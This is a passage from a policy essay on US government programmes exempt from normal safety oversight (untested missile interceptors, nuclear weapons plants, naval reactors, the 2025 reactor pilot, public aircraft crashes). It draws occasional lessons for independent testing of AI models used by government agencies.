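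GAO accepted that there might be no time for an operational test before the deadline. Rather than ask the Pentagon to delay, it recommended independent tests of each version once it was in service, a form of parallel testing. The Pentagon refused, saying the law didn't require operational tests of items still in development.

The agency lowered the first interceptor into its silo at Fort Greely, Alaska, on 22 July 2004. In the next two intercept tests, in December 2004 and February 2005, the interceptors never left the ground because of a software error in a diagnostic check and a faulty stabiliser in the silo. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* report of March 2007 says the system's first successful intercept since 2002 came in the 2006 fiscal year. The United States therefore had interceptors in silos for more than a year before one of that type hit a target in a test.

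GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* report of March 2006 found that the agency had fielded its first set of missile defences faster than planned, but had fielded fewer units and spent about $1 billion more than its goal of $6.7 billion. Most of the extra cost came from maintaining equipment already in the field.

### The CE-II kill vehicle

The agency then developed a new kill vehicle, the Capability Enhancement II (CE-II), to follow the original CE-I. It built and delivered the CE-II before the design had hit a target. In 2010 the CE-II failed both of its intercept tests.

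The agency discovered a design flaw in the new kill vehicle only after the second failure, in December. According to Mostly Missile Defense's *The Real Reasons for the GMD Testing Delays and Problems* (2013), the flaw involved one or more parts that the CE-I didn't use. By then ten CE-II interceptors were in silos, about a third of the fleet. The agency had also begun to remove CE-I interceptors, which had worked in tests, to make room for new CE-IIs, even though the CE-II had never worked in a test.

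The Missile Defense Agency stopped deliveries in 2011, after 12 interceptors. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that the cost of flight tests to confirm the design rose from $236 million to about $1 billion, and that the ten deployed interceptors would need refitting. The repaired CE-II finally hit a long-range target in June 2014, using tracking data from a Navy ship and a floating radar. The agency's director at the time presented the results at a conference that August (Syring, 2014).

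The older CE-I also failed a test, in 2013, the system's third failure in a row. GAO's *Missile Defense* follow-up says the Missile Defense Agency expected to keep CE-I interceptors in service until at least the 2024 fiscal year, but had no plans to retest them or fully fix the cause of the failure.

These are some of the main results:

| Date | What the agency tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| By April 2004 | Prototypes, in eight attempts | Five hits |
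| December 2004 and February 2005 | Two interceptors | Neither launched |
| 2006 fiscal year | First full test of one attack scenario | Hit |
| 2010 | CE-II, twice | Both failed |
| 2013 | CE-I | Failed |
| June 2014 | Repaired CE-II | Hit |
| March 2019 | Two interceptors fired at one target | Success |

In the last test, the agency fired two interceptors at the same long-range missile for the first time. According to The National Interest's *Missile Defense in Trouble?*, the test was 13 years late.

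### Was an unproven defence better than none?

In 2002 the United States had no defence against long-range missiles, and officials worried that North Korea would soon have them. Kadish argued for "early deployment of a limited but effective capability" that the agency could improve over time. The general argument from urgency was unusually strong here, because a single missile could have destroyed a city. Even an interceptor with a one-in-three chance of working would have been useful if North Korea had attacked. It might also have helped to deter an attack, since North Korea couldn't have been sure that the interceptor would fail.

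The argument justifies the first few interceptors. It is much weaker for the CE-II, because the country already had a limited defence by 2010. Waiting for one successful test would have kept the older, probably better interceptors in place for longer.

The argument also depends on people knowing that the defence is limited. In 2004 the agency predicted "with confidence" that the system would protect the whole country against a small attack from north-east Asia. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Technical Realities* (2004) called official claims about the system's reliability "irresponsible exaggerations" and said it had no demonstrated ability to defend anyone. GAO was more moderate but also found that the agency lacked the test data to support its prediction. A president who believed the prediction might have taken more risks in a crisis.

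A shared design flaw makes such overconfidence worse. Suppose each interceptor has a five-in-eight chance of hitting its target, as in the early tests, and one miss doesn't make another more likely. Firing two would then stop an incoming missile about 86% of the time. But if both have the same flaw, the second may fail for the same reason, and firing more won't help much. Copies of an AI model also share their faults, although replacing software is usually much cheaper than refitting a rocket.

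North Korea didn't successfully test an intercontinental missile until July 2017, so the Pentagon probably had more time than it feared, and a delay of two or three years would probably have done no harm. Officials couldn't have known this in 2002, so it doesn't show that their decision was unreasonable.

### How much the missing tests mattered

Hitting a warhead in space is extremely difficult, and more testing wouldn't have made it easy. Early fielding can't explain the failure of the Pentagon's next kill vehicle, which was cancelled in August 2019, before it reached any silo. Defense News (2020) reported that its estimated cost had risen by more than 230% in four years and that the Pentagon blamed "technical design problems".

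The CE-II would probably have failed its first tests under the normal rules too, and the agency would still have had to pay to find the flaw, redesign the part and test it again. Much of the increase to $1 billion might have happened anyway. The main effect of fielding the CE-II before testing it was that the agency had already delivered 12 interceptors when it discovered the flaw. That led to the refitting, some of the disruption to production, and the years in which about a third of the fleet had a kill vehicle that had never worked in a test.

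The agency's own intercept test revealed the problem, so the agency could have avoided most of the waste without an independent test if it had run its own before delivering the interceptors. An operational test might have found other faults, but nobody can say which ones.

The operational-test law also might not have stopped the agency, because a normal programme can build some weapons before its operational test, and a dozen CE-IIs might have counted as low-rate production. The requirements process that Rumsfeld set aside would probably have made more difference, because the system would have had to reach an agreed level of performance before deployment. Without the exemption, the system would most likely have arrived a few years later, with fewer faulty interceptors and a more realistic account of what it could do.

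The harm from fielding the system before testing it was wasted money and false confidence. The system has never faced a real attack, and no public record links the missing tests to an accident, partly because a faulty interceptor does little damage while it sits in a silo. An AI agent with the same kind of hidden flaw could do harm every day that an agency used it.

The Pentagon was slow to change its approach. After the 2014 success, GAO recommended that the agency wait for a successful intercept test before producing an upgraded kill vehicle. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *More Problems with U.S. Missile Defense Interceptors* quotes the Pentagon's reply that waiting would "unacceptably increase the risk" of missing its target of 44 interceptors by the end of 2017. The Pentagon agreed only to delay deploying the new interceptors. It was using its deadline as a reason not to test, as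 GAO had warned in 1983.

In December 2017 Congress added parts of the missile defence system to the operational-test law by name, so the Missile Defense Agency can no longer avoid the law by classing them as research. Even the amended law only stops production beyond the low-rate stage, so the Pentagon could still put a small number of untested interceptors on alert. A Pentagon memo of March 2020 put the agency under more outside oversight, according to Inside Defense. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance still supports the 2002 approach and has asked the Pentagon to restore the agency's original powers, arguing that the United States has made its fastest technical progress when it gave a single organisation the freedom to innovate.

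## Nuclear plants outside the civilian licensing system

Unlike a faulty interceptor, which does little damage in its silo, a badly run nuclear plant can contaminate the land and water around it. An American company that wants to operate a civilian reactor therefore needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent agency that began work in 1975. The NRC doesn't build or own reactors, and it can refuse a licence, so it is a much stronger outside check than any that exists for AI.

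Three government programmes have operated without NRC licences. The nuclear weapons plants left some of the most contaminated sites in the country, while the navy's reactors have an excellent safety record. The third, which began in 2025, lets private companies build test reactors under the Energy Department's authority.

### The weapons plants

The federal government owned the factories that made its nuclear weapons and hired companies to run them. The Atomic Energy Commission supervised these contractors until 1975, and the Energy Department took over in 1977. In place of civilian licensing, the agency that hired the contractors and set their production targets also wrote the safety rules and checked whether the contractors followed them.

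Rocky Flats, near Denver, made plutonium cores for nuclear weapons from the early 1950s. Plutonium can catch fire in air, and the plant had serious fires in 1957 and 1969. Drums of contaminated oil also leaked onto open ground, and the wind carried some of the soil off the site. After the 1969 fire, scientists who didn't work for the plant tested soil nearby and found plutonium, much of it from the earlier leaks.

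On 6 June 1989, agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided Rocky Flats to look for evidence of environmental crimes. The plant stopped making plutonium cores that year and never restarted. In 1992 its former operator, Rockwell International, pleaded guilty to ten environmental offences and paid an $18.5 million fine.

Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium from 1944 to 1987. In its early years it released large amounts of radioactive iodine, which settled on pasture and got into milk. The operators released some of it deliberately, including in a secret experiment in December 1949 to help the military learn how to detect Soviet plutonium production. The public learned about the early releases only in 1986, when the Energy Department published thousands of pages of records. A large federal study later found no clear link between the iodine and thyroid disease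 in the area, but the site itself is contaminated. Hanford has 177 underground tanks of radioactive waste, and officials believe dozens have leaked.

The Energy Department expects the remaining clean-up of its sites to cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Law360's *GAO Finds Flaws With DOE's Nuclear Cleanup Contract Model* reports that the department's new type of clean-up contract has not consistently produced faster work, better results or more reliable costs.

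### How much of the damage came from the exemption

The weapons plants were under Cold War pressure to produce, operated in secret and were free from outside regulation, so it is hard to say how much harm each factor caused. A contractor under orders to make more plutonium had a reason to put off dealing with waste. Neighbours couldn't complain about risks that were kept secret from them.

An ordinary licence might not have helped much in the early years. Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission licensed civilian plants as well, and was also supposed to promote nuclear power. It licensed a commercial plant at West Valley, New York, that recovered plutonium and uranium from used fuel. The plant ran from 1966 to 1972, and the clean-up has lasted for decades.

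Outside regulation could have made more difference later. The Energy Department argued that its weapons work was exempt from the federal law on hazardous waste, until a federal court in Tennessee rejected that argument in 1984. The Rocky Flats prosecution relied partly on this law. If environmental inspectors had been able to enforce such rules from the mid-1970s, they would probably have found some of the leaks earlier and forced contractors to store waste more safely. But they couldn't have undone the contamination of the 1940s and 1950s, and enforcement would probably have made production slower and more expensive.

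In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board as an outside check. Its experts inspect the weapons sites and send recommendations to the Secretary of Energy, who must publicly accept or reject them. The board can't fine a contractor or close a plant, so its influence depends on access and publicity. In 2018 a Department of Energy order restricted the board's access to staff and information, and Congress strengthened the board's legal right of access the following year.

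This is a useful model for testing AI that agencies use. CAISI can't block a release either, and no law makes an agency respond in public to its findings. A duty to respond would be a small burden and would make it harder for an agency to ignore a serious fault. But the board, unlike CAISI, had the advantage of reviewing facilities that the government was already using.

### The navy's reactors

The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program designs, builds and maintains the reactors in American submarines and aircraft carriers. These reactors do not need an NRC licence, and the 1988 law excludes them from the safety board's jurisdiction, so they formally have less outside supervision than the weapons plants.

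The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025) reports that by the end of 2024 it was operating 97 reactors and had accumulated more than 7,600 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). The programme says it has never had an adverse effect on human health or environmental quality. Jill Hruby, then head of the agency that contains the programme, called its safety record "near flawless" (Hruby, in *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby at Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program 75th Anniversary*).

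These are the programme's own claims, but some outside evidence supports them. GAO, which had criticised other parts of the Energy Department many times, examined the programme's laboratories and training sites in 1991 and found no significant deficiencies. No public record shows a meltdown on an American naval vessel. Two nuclear submarines, the *Thresher* and the *Scorpion*, sank in the 1960s with 228 people aboard, but investigators didn't attribute either loss to a nuclear accident. The *Thresher*'s reactor probably shut down during the emergency, which left the crew without the power to drive the submarine to the surface. The navy later changed its procedures so that crews could restore power faster.

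The navy's good record doesn't prove that its system is safer than licensing. Licensed American power reactors have had one major accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, in very roughly 5,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the navy's 7,600 reactor-years would produce about 1.5 accidents on average, with about a one-in-five chance of none. Naval reactors are also smaller than most commercial ones and spend much of their time at low power.

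### What the navy put in place of a licence

A single director is responsible for a naval reactor from its design to its disposal. Admiral Hyman Rickover, the first, held the job for more than three decades. He often said of responsibility, "You may share it with others, but your portion is not diminished," according to the American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime*. A 1982 executive order, which Congress later made law, gives each director an eight-year term and makes the director answerable to both the navy and the Energy Department. The current director told senators that he directly supervises the programme's laboratories and related work at shipyards (Houston, 2025).

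The director's engineers also approve designs, materials and operating procedures, and neither a contractor nor a ship's captain can waive a requirement to meet a deadline. The director's representatives at laboratories and shipyards report to headquarters rather than to the local manager. Examiners test the crews before and during their service.

Finally, the programme has asked civilian regulators to review its new reactor designs. The NRC and its committee of outside experts can comment on a design, but the navy doesn't need their approval. Their reviews give the programme's engineers a chance to learn of mistakes they missed.

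Houston (2024) calls the programme's supervision of its own work "regulatory oversight", but it isn't independent, because the same organisation designs the reactors and wants them at sea. This supervision has also had failures. In 2007 the navy found that sailors on the submarine *Hampton* had skipped checks of the reactor's water and falsified the records. In 2014 it found widespread cheating on exams at a training site in South Carolina. The navy punished people in both cases, and neither led to a known reactor accident.

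### Why the two programmes differed so much

Both programmes worked in secret under Cold War pressure, and neither needed a licence. These shared conditions can't explain the difference by themselves.

The explanation is partly technical. A naval reactor keeps its fuel sealed in metal, whereas Hanford dissolved used fuel in acid to extract the plutonium and Rocky Flats cut and shaped plutonium metal. These processes produce far more liquid waste and dust, so even an excellent manager would have found a weapons plant harder to keep clean than a submarine.

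People in the navy and at the weapons plants also had different incentives to prevent accidents. A submarine's crew sleep close to its reactor. In a serious accident, the navy could lose the ship and the fleet's access to foreign harbours, which currently covers more than 150 ports in over 50 countries and dependencies. At the weapons plants, much of the harm came slowly and affected neighbours, who often knew nothing about it. A plant manager could meet his production target and leave the waste for his successors.

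The naval director's long term and responsibility for each reactor throughout its life made that much harder, since the programme would have to repair and dispose of whatever it built. Strong internal review can probably replace a licence when the reviewer has real authority and suffers the consequences of failure. But the navy programme is only one example, and its success may be due partly to Rickover himself.

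The Pentagon would struggle to copy the navy's arrangement for AI. It buys frontier models from companies instead of designing them, and those companies replace them every few months. No single official is responsible for a model from training to retirement. The January 2026 strategy also lets a board waive internal requirements that slow projects down, while the navy's system depends on engineers who can refuse to waive them. The Pentagon's incentives for safety would be most like the navy's when a model could endanger its own users, and would be weakest when the model attacks somebody else's computers.

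### The 2025 reactor pilot programme

The third programme began with an executive order, *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (Federal Register, 2025), which President Trump signed on 23 May 2025. The order directs the Energy Department to approve at least three test reactors, with the goal of each reaching criticality by 4 July 2026. A reactor is critical when its chain reaction sustains itself.

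American law generally requires a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for a reactor that demonstrates a design's suitability for commercial use. Trump's order defines the testing of advanced reactors under the Energy Department's control as research, as long as they don't produce commercial electricity. It then relies on an older exemption for reactors built "under contract with and for the account of" the department.

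Until then, the department had used its authority mainly for a few reactors on government property. It now applied that authority to private companies' prototypes, including some outside government property. It chose 11 projects that August (Department of Energy, 2025). The companies pay for the reactors themselves, so the government isn't buying a product as it did at the weapons plants. But the government wants the reactors built, and the president gave the department a deadline.

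The companies still have to pass a substitute review with five stages. They sign a partnership agreement and a nuclear safety design agreement, then submit a preliminary and a final safety analysis. The department approves each analysis and checks that the staff and equipment are ready before it allows the reactor to start. The review can be quick. According to POWER's *Valar Atomic’s Ward 250 Becomes Second Reactor to Go Critical*, the department approved the preliminary analysis from Valar Atomics, a Californian start-up, in February 2026 and the final one on 23 April, and the company's reactor went critical eight weeks later.

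*The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (Brumfiel, NPR, 2026) reports that about 30 department experts, with around a dozen on loan from the NRC, had 11 designs to review. The department's nuclear office also asked universities for volunteers to help speed up the safety reviews (NPR, 2025). The NRC itself only consults on the programme.

Trump's order also gives each applicant a team of officials to speed it through the process. The team must include people with the power to approve or oppose the application, and every member reports directly to the Secretary of Energy. Brumfiel points out that senior officials could use this arrangement to press lower-level reviewers to hurry, though there is no public evidence that they did. The naval programme, by contrast, protects its engineers from such pressure.

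### The rewritten safety rules

The department regulates its reactors partly through internal "orders", which it can change without asking for public comment. In late 2025 it rewrote more than a dozen of them for the pilot programme and gave copies to the companies, but not to the public. NPR obtained the new orders and found them about 750 pages shorter than the old ones, a cut of roughly two-thirds.

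The number of pages is a poor measure of safety, since long rules can repeat themselves. Some specific changes matter more:

- The orders drop the principle that operators should keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", even when it is already below the legal limit.
- A reactor no longer needs a named engineer who understands each critical safety system and takes responsibility for it.
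- Operators can let workers receive a higher dose of radiation before an official accident investigation begins.
- A 23-page order replaces more than 500 pages on security, including detailed rules on guards' training and working hours.
- Radioactive discharges into sewers "should be avoided", where the old rule generally prohibited them.

The second change contrasts with the naval programme, which puts great weight on personal responsibility. The first is more debatable. Kathryn Huff, who headed the department's nuclear office from 2022 to 2024, agrees that the exposure principle is worth re-examining, because operators have sometimes applied it too strictly. Dropping it could also cut building costs by allowing thinner concrete shielding. But Huff told NPR that she would have wanted a public discussion of the environmental changes.

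The department published the orders in February 2026, about a month after Brumfiel's story, in response to a freedom of information request. It said the orders modernised the process "while maintaining safety and security standards", according to NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026). It described the early copies as part of an "iterative effort" with the companies, though the ones NPR saw were marked "Approved", with no sign that they were drafts.

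Shorter rules might not save much time. Christopher Hanson, a former NRC chairman whom Trump fired in 2025, said explicit requirements had helped contractors know how to comply. Tison Campbell, a former NRC lawyer, worried that companies following the looser orders would break other laws still in force, such as the Clean Water Act.

### What the companies have built

Four new reactors reached criticality by the deadline, and the government celebrated beating its target of three. POWER's *Aalo Atomics’ Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL* gives their dates. *Oklo’s Groves Becomes Fifth DOE Pilot Reactor to Reach Criticality* (Patel, 2026) reports that Oklo's reactor followed in August and was the first on private land.

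| Company and reactor | Site | First critical in 2026 | Programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antares, Mark-0 | Idaho National Laboratory | 4 June | Pilot |
| Valar, Ward 250 | Utah San Rafael Energy Lab | 18 June | Pilot |
| Deployable Energy, Unity | Idaho National Laboratory | 30 June | Separate "Launch Pad" scheme |
| Aalo, Critical Test Reactor | Idaho National Laboratory | 4 July | Pilot |
| Oklo, Groves-1 | Lockhart, Texas | August | Pilot |

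The government's claim depends on a generous reading of its own order, which called for three reactors in a pilot programme "outside the National Laboratories". Only Valar's met that description by 4 July. The companies were still remarkably fast. Huff had said research reactors usually take at least two years from the start of construction, while Aalo says it took eight months.

Starting up these four reactors provided little evidence about safety. They first went critical at "zero power", which means they produced almost no heat. A reactor at zero power also builds up very little radioactive waste, so even a bad accident would release much less radioactive material than one at a plant that had run for months. Engineers can use zero-power tests to check whether they predicted the core's behaviour correctly, but not to find out whether the cooling system will work for a year or whether a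 small company's staff will stay careful once the work becomes routine.

Even small reactors can cause fatal accidents. SL-1, a small Army reactor in Idaho, also had no civilian licence. In January 1961, an operator pulled one of its control rods out too far during maintenance. The reactor's power surged within a fraction of a second, causing an explosion that killed all three men there. The design was partly to blame, because moving one rod was enough to cause the surge. Good independent reviewers might have objected to that.

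Harder tests have begun or will begin soon. Valar said in June that it had started to raise its reactor's power. World Nuclear News' *US test reactor cleared for operations* (2026) reports that the department had cleared Groves-1 for unrestricted operations by 12 November. Oklo will use the reactor for research and staff training. Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026) reports that another company, Radiant, was in its final readiness review in late November. Radiant plans to run its reactor for the equivalent of 60 full-power days, and its safety analysis is the first of these to cover operation at full power. Antares has dismantled Mark-0 to make room for a reactor that it plans to run for six months in 2027.

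None of these accounts mentions a radiation accident. That is mildly encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the rewritten rules are safe, because the reactors have run only briefly and mostly at low power. The weapons plants also looked safe to most outsiders for decades.

### The dispute over the pilot programme

Supporters of the pilot programme see the exemption from licensing as a way to do more testing and find faults sooner. Breakthrough Journal's *From Paper to Real-Life Reactors* argues that nuclear companies have often gone straight from a design to a full commercial plant, where every unsolved problem is expensive. A small prototype lets them "build, test, learn, and improve before scaling".

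This is a strong argument, and it distinguishes the programme from missile defence, where the Pentagon put interceptors on alert before it had tested them. The test reactors don't sell electricity, and a commercial version will still need an NRC licence. In October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that lets applicants use data from the department's test reactors, but the NRC still evaluates each commercial project's safety independently. If that evaluation stays rigorous, the exemption covers only the prototypes and could improve the evidence for later commercial licences.

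The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives* calls the programme "a massive experiment in the deregulation of novel, untested nuclear facilities". The group says Trump created it to get round the NRC's stricter rules, and fears that the changes could spread to other reactors. The department's request for applications gives this concern some support, since it said that approved designs "can and will be fast tracked" for NRC licensing, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE fast tracks test reactor projects* (2025). Some prototypes are also very close to the commercial product. The Vanguard USA's *Last Energy’s Texas pilot reactor clears DOE safety analysis* reports that Last Energy's test reactor uses the same full-scale core as the plant the company wants to sell. NRC reviewers may find it harder to reject such a design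 after another part of the government has approved and celebrated it.

Without the exemption, most of these reactors would probably not have started by July 2026. The NRC took a little over two years to approve construction of Kairos Power's test reactor, Hermes, and Kairos then needed a separate licence to operate it. The NRC has since sped up, so the delay for a new applicant might have been a year or two. It is hard to see how that delay would have harmed the public. Breakthrough Journal, which supports the programme, accepts that officials chose the date for effect and not to meet a specific need.

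The department could also have published the new orders when it gave them to the companies, and kept the rule that a named engineer must understand each safety system, without losing much speed. A better test of the programme will come in 2027, when several companies plan to run reactors at full power. Outsiders can learn from that test only if the department publishes faults and near misses as readily as it has announced start-ups.

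## Government aircraft outside civilian safety rules

A single director is responsible for all the navy's reactors from design to disposal, while responsibility for government aircraft is more divided. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies and supervises civilian aircraft, but when a flight serves a government purpose, the agency that ordered it takes over much of that job. Before two fatal accidents, in 2008 and 2025, the FAA and another agency each had information that could have exposed the danger, but neither acted on it.

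### What makes an aircraft "public"

A civilian aircraft normally needs an FAA-approved design and a certificate that the individual aircraft is fit to fly. Its operator must also follow FAA rules on maintenance and flight limits. American law exempts "public aircraft" from most of these rules. The law firm Shackelford's *Does a sheriff departments air trauma transport qualify for public aircraft status* explains that, to qualify, a flight must serve a governmental function, such as national defence, firefighting or law enforcement. It can't have a commercial purpose, which the U.S. Code defines, roughly, as carrying people or goods for pay.

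A contractor's aircraft can qualify too. FAA guidance (1995) treats the definition as "operational", so an aircraft's status depends on what it is doing. A company's helicopter could be a public aircraft while it carries firefighters for the US Forest Service, and a civil one the next week when it lifts timber for a sawmill.

The wording of a federal rule can exempt public aircraft. One rule forbids anyone to operate a "civil aircraft" outside the limits in its approved flight manual, so it does not cover public aircraft, which are by definition not civil. Rules written for all aircraft, such as those on giving way, apply to both kinds.

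There are good reasons to treat government flights differently. An old military plane converted to fight fires may never have had a full civilian certificate, and a fire agency knows more than the FAA about flying low over burning forest. But the agency also becomes responsible for making sure the aircraft is safe, and it may not have engineers or inspectors like the FAA's.

### The air tankers and the Weaverville helicopter

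In the summer of 2002, two large air tankers, which drop retardant on wildfires, broke up when their wings failed, one over California and the other over Colorado. All five people on board died. Both tankers were decades-old military aircraft that a contractor flew for the Forest Service, and investigators found fatigue cracks in their wings. In 2004 the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, concluded that the government had no effective way to ensure such aircraft stayed airworthy. The Forest Service and the Interior Department then ended their contracts for 33 large tankers, and only some returned to service after closer inspection.

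On 5 August 2008, a Sikorsky S-61N helicopter took off from a mountain clearing near Weaverville, California, with 13 people aboard. It hit trees, crashed and burned. Seven firefighters, the pilot and a Forest Service inspector died. Carson Helicopters, a contractor, supplied the helicopter and its two pilots, and the Forest Service operated it as a public flight.

According to the NTSB's *Crash During Takeoff of Carson Helicopters, Inc., Firefighting Helicopter* (2010), the probable causes included Carson deliberately understating the helicopter's empty weight, altering a chart to exaggerate how much it could lift, and using an unapproved method that assumed its engines were stronger than the guaranteed minimum. The NTSB also blamed insufficient oversight by the Forest Service and the FAA.

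Pilots work out how much they can carry by looking up what the helicopter can lift at a given altitude and temperature, then subtracting the weight of the empty helicopter, its fuel and its crew. That morning the pilot calculated that he could carry 2,552 pounds. But his figure for the empty weight was 1,437 pounds below the NTSB's estimate, according to the news site Wildfire Today. Correcting that error alone would have reduced that to 1,115 pounds, less than half the weight of the ten firefighters the helicopter had carried earlier that day. The true limit was even lower, because the altered chart overstated what the helicopter could lift.

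| Record | Empty weight in pounds |
|---|---|
| Carson's bid to the Forest Service, from a weighing in January 2008 | 12,013 |
| Carson's other record of the same weighing | 12,328 |
| The pilot's figure, which added seats to the weight in the bid | 12,408 |
| Carson's other record, after it added a water tank and a hoist in March | 13,553 |
| NTSB's estimate for the day of the crash | 13,845 |

The record in Carson's bid listed the 1,090-pound water tank as on board during the January weighing, with what looked like a tick written over a zero. Any reader would have thought the 12,013 pounds included the tank. The record also gave scale readings to a tenth of a pound, although the scales it listed could show only whole pounds. The maintenance director at Carson's Oregon business told investigators that someone had changed the numbers to get the weight they wanted.

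### A check that relied on the contractor's figures

The Forest Service required the pilot to fill in load forms, and on the day of the crash its inspector questioned him about the calculations, reviewed them and then flew with him. These checks could catch an arithmetic mistake but not a false weight. An agency that reviews an AI developer's test results without testing the model itself has the same problem.

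The FAA had a chance to notice as well, because Carson's companies held FAA operating certificates. NTSB investigators later obtained three 2007 weighing records for the helicopter, one from the FAA and two from people it had authorised to do certification work. All three weights were higher than the one in the bid. Carson changed the helicopter's equipment between weighings, so the numbers didn't have to match. But anyone who had compared them with the bid would have had good reason to weigh the helicopter, and nobody in either agency seems to have done so.

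The FAA also told investigators that the pilot's performance charts didn't apply to the helicopter as Carson had equipped it. Using one of them this way on a civil flight would have broken the rule on flight-manual limits, but the rule didn't cover the Forest Service's flight because it was public.

Full civilian rules might not have prevented the crash. The FAA already supervised Carson and missed the problem, and a company willing to deceive one agency might have deceived another. The exemption also doesn't explain the lack of crash-resistant seats and fuel tanks, which made the accident deadlier. The helicopter's design dated from 1961 and met the standards of its time, so civilian operators could fly with similar equipment. An independent weighing before the Forest Service accepted the helicopter would have cost little and exposed the largest lie.

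The Forest Service ended Carson's contract after the crash. AIN's *Carson Crash Triggers Criminal Probe* (2010) reports that several federal criminal investigations followed. In 2015 a judge sentenced the company's former vice-president to more than 12 years in prison. The NTSB asked the FAA to clarify its authority over public aircraft and to document who was responsible where the FAA had no authority. In 2011 the FAA announced that it would treat a contractor's flights as civil unless the government agency had declared in writing that they were public. The declaration requires an official to accept responsibility before the flight, though it doesn't prevent a helicopter from flying overweight.

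There don't appear to be any sound figures comparing the accident rates of public and civil aircraft. Firefighting crews fly heavily loaded aircraft low over mountains, often in smoke, so even a much higher accident rate for public aircraft wouldn't show that the exemption caused it.

### The collision over the Potomac

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The exemption here was from an operating rule, not a test before use, so the collision is weaker evidence about testing than the missile defence case. But it shows what can happen when an agency decides for itself how far its exemption extends.

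The rule concerns ADS-B Out, equipment that broadcasts an aircraft's position. ADS-B In receives these broadcasts and can show pilots the traffic around them. Aircraft in busy airspace generally have to broadcast, but FAA rules let military aircraft fly without broadcasting. The military has a fair reason to want this exception, because anyone with a cheap receiver can follow the signal and might learn where a senior official is going.

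The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) shows that the Army applied this exemption widely. Under the helicopter unit's procedures, crews were not to use ADS-B Out on sensitive missions, which included training flights to mission sites. The Black Hawk was in the air for its pilot's annual evaluation, a routine check flight that the procedures therefore treated as sensitive.

However, someone had set up the helicopter's transponder wrongly at installation, which stopped it from broadcasting, so the procedures may not be why it was silent. Investigators found the transponder switched on, although KSL's *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* attributes the silence to security concerns. The FAA had no ADS-B data from that helicopter for the two years before the crash. The exemption probably helped to hide the fault, because nobody would think it odd that an Army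 helicopter near Washington wasn't broadcasting.

### The part the missing signal played

The NTSB concluded that a working broadcast wouldn't have improved the traffic information the jet's crew received, because the jet had no ADS-B In to receive it. It wouldn't have helped the controller either, because radar was already tracking the helicopter. The jet's older collision-warning system had also detected the helicopter, but that system doesn't tell pilots how to avoid a collision so close to the ground.

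The NTSB instead put much of the blame on the FAA, which had placed a helicopter route close to the approach to a runway and failed to review it regularly. Air traffic staff had repeatedly raised concerns. The tower also relied heavily on pilots to see and avoid each other, even at night, and one controller was handling both helicopters and planes.

The helicopter's crew made mistakes too. They twice reported they could see the jet, apparently without correctly identifying it. When the controller told them to pass behind it, one of them happened to press the radio switch for 0.8 seconds, which blocked those words. They were also flying above the route's maximum altitude. The Army hadn't made sure its pilots understood how inaccurate their altimeters could be.

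Equipment to receive broadcasts would have mattered much more than the helicopter's missing signal. A collision-avoidance system using ADS-B In could have first alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). The system could have detected the helicopter even without ADS-B Out, because ground stations can relay radar positions to aircraft with ADS-B In. The NTSB has recommended since 2008 that the FAA require ADS-B In, but the FAA has never done so.

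The collision would probably still have happened without the military exemption, though someone might have found the faulty transponder sooner. The gap in the civilian rules did more harm than the exemption.

### How responsibility fell between two agencies

The FAA designed the helicopter route and had data showing repeated close encounters near the airport. The Army had evidence that its pilots regularly flew too high on these routes, but it had no programme to monitor flight data from helicopters near major airports. Most of the Army pilots investigators interviewed wrongly believed that staying at or below the route's altitude would keep them clear of airliners. The Army relied on the FAA's route to keep aircraft apart, while the FAA relied on Army pilots to fly it correctly and look out for traffic. The NTSB found that poor data sharing among the Army, the FAA and the airlines made the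 danger harder to identify.

The Army's own investigation, which it released in October 2026, found "breakdowns across all layers of conflict management", according to Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026).

At Weaverville, the Forest Service had a false weight for the helicopter, and the FAA had a record that might have cast doubt on it. Both agencies had duties, and more rules for either one wouldn't necessarily have helped. Someone needed to be responsible for that specific helicopter in the condition in which it flew.

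A modified AI model could fall into the same kind of gap. An intelligence agency might assume that CAISI had tested its version, while CAISI assumed that the agency had. A rule naming one body to test the version in use, with the agency's own tools and permissions, would prevent this.

### What Congress did

Congress first changed the rules through the annual defence act for 2026. Flying's *Senate Passes Helicopter Safety Legislation* reports that the Senate passed the act in December 2025 and approved a stricter bill, the ROTOR Act, on the same day. The defence act required military aircraft to broadcast their position within 30 miles of Washington but allowed waivers, including for national security. According to Flying, the NTSB strongly opposed this section because it thought the section gave military training flights "unfettered access" to the airspace.

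The ROTOR Act would have replaced that section and required ADS-B In on both commercial and military flights in busy airspace. The Senate passed it unanimously, but the Pentagon then withdrew its support because of the demands on military aircraft. On 24 February 2026 the House voted 264 to 133 in favor, one vote short of the two-thirds it needed, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

The House later passed its own bill, the ALERT Act. CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* says the bill would close the "military loophole" by requiring crews to broadcast on non-sensitive missions. But the Army unit in the collision considered its training flight sensitive, so the rule would have changed little unless someone outside the unit decided what "sensitive" meant.

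On 17 November, leaders from both chambers announced an agreement in principle to require ADS-B In on civilian aircraft that already have to broadcast their position. They were still negotiating the military provisions (Walsh, 2026, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*). Senator Maria Cantwell, one of the negotiators, wants military aircraft to meet the same standards as other aircraft in shared airspace.

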